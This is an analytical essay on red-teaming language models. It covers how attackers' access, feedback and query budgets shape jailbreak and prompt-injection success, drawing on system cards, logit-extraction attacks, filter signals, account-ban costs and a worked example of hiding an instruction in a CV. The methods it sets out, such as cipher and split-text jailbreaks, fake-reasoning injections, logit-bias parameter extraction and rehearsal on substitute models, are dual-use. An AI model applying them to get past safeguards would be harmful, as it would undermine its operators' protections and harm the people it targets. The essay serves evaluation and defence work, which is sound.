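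The documentation covered the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging them. Anthropic said it helped testers focus on promising areas instead of searching blindly. Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked MELON that such knowledge can be as valuable as feedback.

The testers found several serious flaws. Early filters let content through if it carried a false note saying a person had reviewed it. Other attacks used ciphers, or split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. One universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests, encoded harmful exchanges in a way the filters couldn't detect. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for that one attack would have left the safeguards open to related attacks. The testers also built an automated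 system that improved a weak universal jailbreak step by step until it was effective.

Anthropic doesn't say which kind of access led to which flaw. It describes the attacks that split up harmful text as tailored to its defences, so the documentation or the scores probably helped with those. But the testers also had expert staff, months of time and, in critical phases, daily contact with Anthropic's engineers. Any of these could explain why they found flaws that others had missed.

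Britain's AISI also says that access mattered. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it reports that its evaluations benefited from the in-depth access that both Anthropic and OpenAI provided, including tools and details of safeguards that aren't public. The testers' own judgement deserves some weight, but it is no more specific than Anthropic's account about what each resource contributed. A direct test would be simple in principle: two similar teams would attack the same filter for the same length of time, and only one would see its scores.

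### Google's tests of Gemini

Google has tested Gemini with attackers that receive different kinds of feedback. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an agent that can read and send email. The user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number, earlier in the conversation. The user then asks the agent to summarize the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker.

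Google uses three methods. In Actor Critic, a model writes an injection, receives a score for how likely it is to succeed, and rewrites it. Beam Search begins with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps them if the probability of success rises. The third is a version of TAP, the tree search that Hofer and colleagues also adapted for agents. Google's version receives only the target's generated text, because Google assumes for this method that the attacker has no access to probabilities.

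The TAP attacker sees roughly what someone with an ordinary account would see, while the Actor Critic and Beam Search attackers need numbers that a service may not reveal. Comparing the three attackers' success rates wouldn't measure how much those numbers help, because the attackers also differ in other ways. Actor Critic and TAP both write ordinary language but organise the search differently, and Beam Search produces a different kind of text.

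Experiments on other agents suggest that an attacker loses little without the probabilities. Nasr and colleagues found log-probabilities unhelpful against agents, and TAP beat attacks that used gradients in tests by Hofer and colleagues. Google's mixture of methods is still useful for finding flaws, because a defence that stops one kind of search may not stop another.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes running automated attacks on Gemini constantly, because finding vulnerabilities by hand is too slow when the models change quickly. Defences that worked well against basic attacks became much less effective once the attacker could adapt to them. Google DeepMind then trained Gemini on injections its automated attackers produced, much as OpenAI did with Atlas. For its Workspace products, Google also looks for new attacks through human red teaming and external programmes.

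### What system cards report

Developers usually publish their test results in system cards. OpenAI's card for Astra explains the number of attempts better than it explains what feedback the attacker saw.

OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts that attackers such as GPT-Red had written to break earlier models. In a second test, attackers held conversations with Astra and adjusted their strategy to its answers. OpenAI reports the results of this second test by the number of attempts allowed, and Astra passes at *n* attempts only if none of them elicits harmful help. Both tests left out the filters and other safeguards that protect the model in real use.

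OpenAI used GPT-Red to test indirect prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan also tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions.

In the sections on these tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether any attacker saw the target's reasoning or token probabilities, and it doesn't give separate results for attackers with and without that access. The table compares what is known about the main tests.

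| Test | What the attacker saw | Attempts | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on Atlas | The agent's full reasoning and actions | Several drafts, number not given | Not stated |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 | Sometimes the full record, often token likelihoods | A limited number of drafts | Off |
| OpenAI: conversations with Astra | At least the model's answers | Results given by budget | Off |
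| OpenAI: GPT-Red against Astra | Not stated | Average over single queries | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Gray Swan's attacks on Astra | Nothing, because the attacks already existed | 1, 10 and 15 | On |
| Kurakin and colleagues: swarm against Gemini | The target's text, with its reasoning either hidden or visible | 150 | Off |

Only Kurakin and colleagues give separate results with and without privileged feedback, and they do so in a research report, not a system card.

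Whether success is measured per query or over many queries can matter as much as the feedback. OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over single queries. If each query independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 queries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, that chance would be 98%. The average probably also includes early drafts that GPT-Red later improved. If so, its finished attacks would succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

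Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of prompt injection against coding agents. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the card, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks at 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are rates per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Fable 5 and 99% of the time against Opus 4.8. If they are the shares of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, both models are far safer than that.

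Another system card from Anthropic has separate sections for external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws. The separation is useful if bounty hunters see only what the product shows them, because their results would then be closer to what a real attacker could achieve.

Results also depend heavily on where the attack enters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. Indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, had average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% on the three GPT-5.6 models, so a single figure for "prompt injection" could hide a more than fiftyfold difference.

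### Flaws found early

The best argument for inside access is that developers can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that plants text resembling the target's own reasoning, which the target treats as its own conclusions. According to Wallace and colleagues, these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 at rates reaching 95% or more. They succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained against them.

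Researchers outside OpenAI discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time. This makes OpenAI's early discovery more valuable, because outsiders were able to find the flaw too, but it also suggests that inside access gave OpenAI only a short lead. Seeing a target's reasoning should make that reasoning easier to imitate, but the outside researchers succeeded without access to OpenAI's hidden records.

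### Defences tuned to one attacker

A developer that trains its model against its own attacker may end up with a model that resists that attacker and little else. In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies, so the target would have learned to resist only those. Training the attacker against many targets at once produced more varied attacks. In a run with nine targets, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

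They also tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks unlike those it had trained on. It trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and was tested on the stronger half. It was also tested on new datasets and in a new domain, coding agents. Across these tests, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. This is real progress, because the attacks were unusually hard. Many had been chosen because they had worked before. But the results are still far below the more than 96% that GPT-5.6 resisted when GPT-Red targeted it with new attacks.

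Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more against GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trains with, than against attacks from elsewhere, which is a further reason for concern. GPT-Red's success rate per query fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, a factor of 18. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would fall from 44% to 3%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three.

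Tuning to GPT-Red would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in the scenarios. If the attacks in one scenario worked 90% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 5% on Astra, the success rate per attempt would also have fallen by a factor of 18, but the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have fallen only from nearly 100% to 54%. A few very vulnerable scenarios could therefore make the improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark look smaller than it was.

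Whatever the cause, Gray Swan's attacks did better over 15 attempts than expected from GPT-Red's average, even though they used no feedback from Astra. An attacker with inside access may therefore not show testers the worst case.

OpenAI partly guards against tuning by using attackers that played no part in training. Such attackers wrote half of the fixed jailbreak prompts used to test Astra. OpenAI says the attackers in the conversation test were also quite different from those used in training, and Astra improved on earlier models in that test too. Anthropic relies on a wider mix of people. It says public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler flaws.

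### Success rates that outsiders could not reproduce

In tests with inside access, the attacker often gets more feedback than a real attacker would, and the target often has fewer safeguards. Both differences raise the success rate. Wallace and colleagues don't estimate how much either one adds to their figures.

Other differences can lower the success rate measured in an inside test. A real attacker may make far more attempts than the test allows, or use a method that the developer's attacker never learned. The test therefore doesn't give a reliable upper limit on what outsiders could do, even though its attacker gets better feedback than they do.

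This matters less than tuning to one attacker, because it doesn't weaken the product. The vending machine's operator needed to fix the flaws GPT-Red found regardless of how often an outsider would have found them. It causes harm when a customer uses the published rates to choose between models. OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 0.41% aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different attackers and scenarios, and possibly different units.

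## What real attackers can see and do

Most outsiders reach a model through the same services as paying customers, so the provider decides how much feedback they get. By late 2026, the leading services returned less information about their models than they had in early 2024, but more about the filters around them.

### Log-probabilities

GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must stop requesting them from the other GPT-6 models when reasoning is on. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, so they may still return log-probabilities in that mode. Anthropic has an interface for software written for OpenAI's service, but it ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer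 forum, Jiri_Podivin was told that Gemini's equivalent interface didn't support them either. Google's own interface may differ.

Log-probabilities were easier to get in 2024, when *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used them to copy part of a model. A language model's last step multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, an attacker who collects lists of logits from more and more prompts will find that the number of linearly independent lists stops growing at *h*. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, it stopped at 2,048, which is the model's true width, *h*.

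No commercial service returned the whole list of logits. Many returned the log-probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias pushes any token into the top few. For two tokens *i* and *j* in the same reply,

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = (*z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) − (*z*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

where *z* is the token's logit and *b* is the bias. The attacker chose the biases, so it can subtract them and get the difference between the original logits. If the service returns five tokens and the attacker uses one of them as a fixed reference, each query reveals four new values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

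Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

Neither feature revealed much alone, but together they let an attacker recover every logit from a service that showed only five numbers. An attacker's feedback therefore depends on what it can control as well as on what the service returns. Providers have since removed other controls too. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rejects requests that supply the opening words of its reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Supplying those words would let an attacker write the affirmative opening that takes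 GCG a lot of computation to produce.

Security may not be the only reason log-probabilities have disappeared. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* points out that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since the first one, o1-preview. An attacker without log-probabilities can still ask the target which of two inputs comes closer to the goal, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues did.

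### Reasoning, refusals and filters

Anthropic never returns a model's raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a second model, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the newest Claude models omit it by default. If a customer tells the model to write its reasoning into the answer instead, a filter may block the request. Outsiders therefore see much less than the attacker OpenAI built for Atlas, which read the agent's full reasoning. But a summary that mentions a suspicious instruction could be as useful to an attacker as the full text.

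Filters have become more informative. In September 2025, Anthropic gave no explanation when a filter stopped a reply. By late 2026, according to its *Refusals and fallback*, it usually named one of five policy areas, such as cyber or biological harm. Anthropic marks a filter's block and the model's own refusal in the same way, but it notes that the category shows which filter acted, so an attacker that sees a category knows that a filter stopped the attempt. When a filter cuts off a reply partway through, the attacker sees the text up to that point and can infer that something in the output, not just the input, triggered the filter.

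On Azure, Microsoft returns an error that names the category that triggered a block. OpenAI's service can give a less obvious signal, because OpenAI may delay replies to a suspected user while it runs further checks, according to *Safety checks*. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* stresses that such a check doesn't mean the user has broken the rules. But an attacker that times the replies may be able to work out which attempts looked suspicious.

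Since June 2026, OpenAI has also let developers receive moderation scores for the input and output along with the reply. The filters that restrict accounts may classify the same text differently, but an attacker could still use these scores to guide a search, whereas the filters themselves return only a verdict.

Anthropic also offers to retry a refused request on another model, which can mislead attackers and testers. If Claude Fable 5 declines a request, Claude Opus 4.8 may answer it, and later requests in that conversation can go straight to Opus for about an hour. The response names the model that answered, but a tester who doesn't check the name could count a success against the wrong model.

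### What a flagged attempt costs

OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. If the requests continue, it cuts off access, usually after seven days. It may also suspend access temporarily for suspicious cybersecurity traffic. Anthropic counts refused requests towards a customer's rate limit. In three categories, including biology, it also charges for requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

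These charges are small. Suppose someone wants Claude Fable 5.2 to give help that its biology filter would block. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt with 2,000 input tokens costs 1.6 cents if the filter blocks it before any output, and 7.6 cents if it gets a reply of 1,500 tokens, including the hidden reasoning.

Losing accounts can cost far more. As a made-up example, suppose the provider closes an account after 40 flagged attempts and a replacement costs $20 to set up. The table compares an attacker who sends crude requests with one who sends cautious ones, assuming both eventually succeed.

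| | Crude attacker | Cautious attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 600 |
| Blocked before any output | 150 | 30 |
| Answered | 50 | 570 |
| Cost of tokens | $6.20 | $43.80 |
| Cost of accounts | $80 (four accounts) | $20 (one account) |
| Total | $86.20 | $63.80 |

The cautious attacker needs three times as many queries but spends less. It would fail a test that allowed only 200 queries, even though a real provider would find it harder to stop. For this kind of attacker, a limit on flagged attempts would be more realistic than a limit on queries. Neither limit accounts for a provider's ability to review past traffic or link several accounts to one person. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5.2 to accept 30 days of data retention, which would help with both.

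When someone attacks through another company's chatbot, that company pays for the tokens. If the company sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can block only the attacker. Otherwise, OpenAI may cut off the whole company. However, the chatbot may show the attacker a generic apology instead of the refusal category.

### Rehearsing a prompt injection

Unlike a jailbreaker, a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV never sees the model's reply. Each application is one query. If the candidate hears nothing back, the model may have ignored the instruction, the software may have removed the hidden text, or a person may have read the CV. An invitation to interview is also weak evidence that the instruction worked, because the candidate might have been invited without it.

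But the candidate can rehearse by writing ten versions of the instructions that a recruiter might give a model and testing 30 drafts of the hidden text against each. At 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output each, these 300 queries would cost $10.80 on Fable 5.2. Because the candidate also plays the recruiter, they see every reply and can have a judge grade it. On an open model, they could also use log-probabilities and gradients, and no provider would be monitoring them.

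Suppose the candidate's best draft succeeds in 60% of rehearsals but only 10% of real attempts, where recruiters use different models, instructions and filters. If the candidate sends it to 20 employers and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 88%. The candidate learns almost nothing from the real attempts, but doesn't need feedback from them to reach those odds.

Being flagged in a rehearsal would do the candidate little harm. A request to approve a CV doesn't obviously belong to any of the four areas that Anthropic specifically names for its filters. Azure's default filters do look for injection attacks, so a candidate rehearsing there could find out which drafts they catch. With GPT-6 Astra, a successful rehearsal might attract attention, because OpenAI monitors the model's work as an agent for misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review. The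 candidate risks more in the real applications than in rehearsal, and more than someone who plants text on an anonymous web page, because the applications carry the candidate's name and an employer who finds the hidden text will probably reject them.

A rehearsal on a substitute model predicts the real result better when the substitute closely matches the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested this with image classifiers in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. Their attackers prepared images on a substitute whose training data, architecture or balance between classes could differ from the target's. A mismatch in any of these noticeably reduced the attacks' success. A real attacker doesn't know in advance which mismatches exist, and so can't tell how far to trust a rehearsal.

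Attackers on language models often have an easier task. Many companies rent the same few models, so an attacker may be able to rehearse on the exact model the victim uses, though without the victim's instructions and tools. If the target is a public product such as the Atlas browser, the attacker can open a personal account and test the whole system on their own mailbox. GPT-Red's attacks on the vending machine show how well rehearsal can work, since it had practiced them on a close simulation.

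### The case that real attackers keep it simple

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems. They believe this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against the attacks in research papers. The title is a response to a question raised after a July 2022 research seminar, where people from industry had repeatedly said that "real attackers guess".

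Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also asked a security company about its phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a few of the others closely and found tricks that had been around for decades.

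Alecci and colleagues cite one study in which people used simple image filters to get pornography past a social network's detector, and another in which Instagram users disguised text in ways that could defeat automatic moderation.

Part of the argument is about the time and money that attacks take. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their expertise. The winners may have saved queries by taking more time, which a query count doesn't show. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

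Real systems also tend to give attackers poor feedback. Facebook's spam detection, another of their case studies, has several layers, and the first are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The system combines the layers' results and delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access. Outsiders usually either had no access or could send queries and see the outputs. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access and can send more queries than is realistic, although all six kinds of attack they considered were possible somewhere. They didn't invite people who worked only with tools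 such as ChatGPT, so the survey is weak evidence about attacks on chatbots.

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. They may have seen little danger or not known how to respond, so their lack of preparation doesn't show that nobody was attacking them.

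Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies shouldn't train models to resist such attacks. Suppose a share *p* of inputs are attacks, the ordinary model has accuracy *A*, and every attack on it succeeds. Suppose also that a resistant model stops all attacks but is less accurate, and that all errors are equally harmful. The resistant model is then worth using only if it loses less than *A* × *p* in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, that limit is 0.95 percentage points, before counting the extra cost of training.

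The acceptable loss therefore depends heavily on the rate of attacks. If attacks rose to 10% of inputs, the acceptable loss would rise to 9.5 points. A decision based on how rare attacks were in the past could quickly become wrong if attacks became cheaper and more common.

### Why the evidence may mislead

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet prove their claim, and their evidence has gaps. They drew their phishing pages from those the detector had classified with low confidence. A very successful gradient attack would have made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so that page wouldn't have been in the sample.

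A similar problem affects any count of detected attacks. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of attackers use optimised inputs, and that defenders detect 50% of simple attacks but only 2% of optimised ones. Then only about one in 476 detected attacks is optimised, and a researcher who examined 285 detected attacks would have a 55% chance of finding no optimised ones. So optimised attacks can be fairly common even when none appear in the record.

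*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports that there is no firm evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and adds no new evidence. It does give a good reason to expect few such attacks in that field, since outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients or easily query it.

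That reason no longer applies when a company publishes the model it uses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a model that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to send each attachment to the right malware scanner, and Google had released the same model, with identical parameters, as open source. The researchers sent samples through Gmail to confirm that it behaved like the public version, then used a form of GCG that changes bytes inside a file. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, so malware could go to the wrong scanner and get through. Google has since deployed a defence that reduced the success rate to 20%, even when 50 bytes were changed.

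The attack shows that gradients can be useful against a real product, but researchers carried it out with Gmail's permission. The study describes harmful gradient attacks on real systems as very rare and gives the usual explanation that an easier method nearly always exists.

AI assistance may weaken that explanation by making sophisticated attacks easier. In *Claudini*, agents wrote and improved gradient-based attack algorithms with little human labour. But AI also makes simple attacks easier, so an attacker looking for the easiest method might still not use gradients.

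Attackers' lack of gradients would give language models only limited protection. An automated attacker that reads replies and rewrites its prompts doesn't need gradients, and attacks optimised with gradients on open models sometimes transfer to closed ones. It matters more whether real attackers automate their search and use what the service returns. UK AISI research from February 2026 showed that block-or-allow responses can be enough for an automated attack on deployed filters.

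### Injections on the web

By early 2026, there were scattered reports of websites that hid instructions for AI agents. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made one of the first large-scale counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

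In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 81% of the injections in their own pages, so most of the people responsible weren't attackers in the usual sense. Another 18% were in content such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and 2% were in users' comments. Across all the data, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. Around 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation, which is closer to what the candidate with the doctored CV wanted.

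The methods were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was a request for random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and headers. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained injections. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and about 1% or less when the input preserved the page's structure.

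Such heavy copying suggests that few of these people tested and improved their text. Some may not have needed to, because an instruction asking for random numbers may be meant only to annoy or expose a bot.

The search method makes these results an unreliable guide to more skilled attackers. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, which they had compiled from known attacks and varied systematically, because more flexible detectors would have needed too much computing power to run on over a billion pages. They then checked the matches by hand, which removed false positives but couldn't recover injections that contained none of the phrases. They found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task partly because they had searched for phrases that do so.

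An injection that an automated attacker had refined over hundreds of rehearsals could easily contain none of those phrases, and a string of nonsense tokens found with gradients wouldn't contain them either. To measure how many injections the search missed, people or a better detector would have to examine a random sample of pages that hadn't been filtered by phrase. Even the known kinds are so rare that a sample of 100,000 pages would contain, on average, less than one affected page. No sample of public pages would include emails, calendar invitations or CVs, where an attacker targeting a particular victim is more likely to hide an injection.

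Providers can see more of the jailbreak attempts made through their own services, but their records have a similar bias. Providers are most likely to notice people who trigger the filters repeatedly, like the crude attacker in the example above. Someone who practices on an open model first may appear in a provider's records only once, with the attempt that works.
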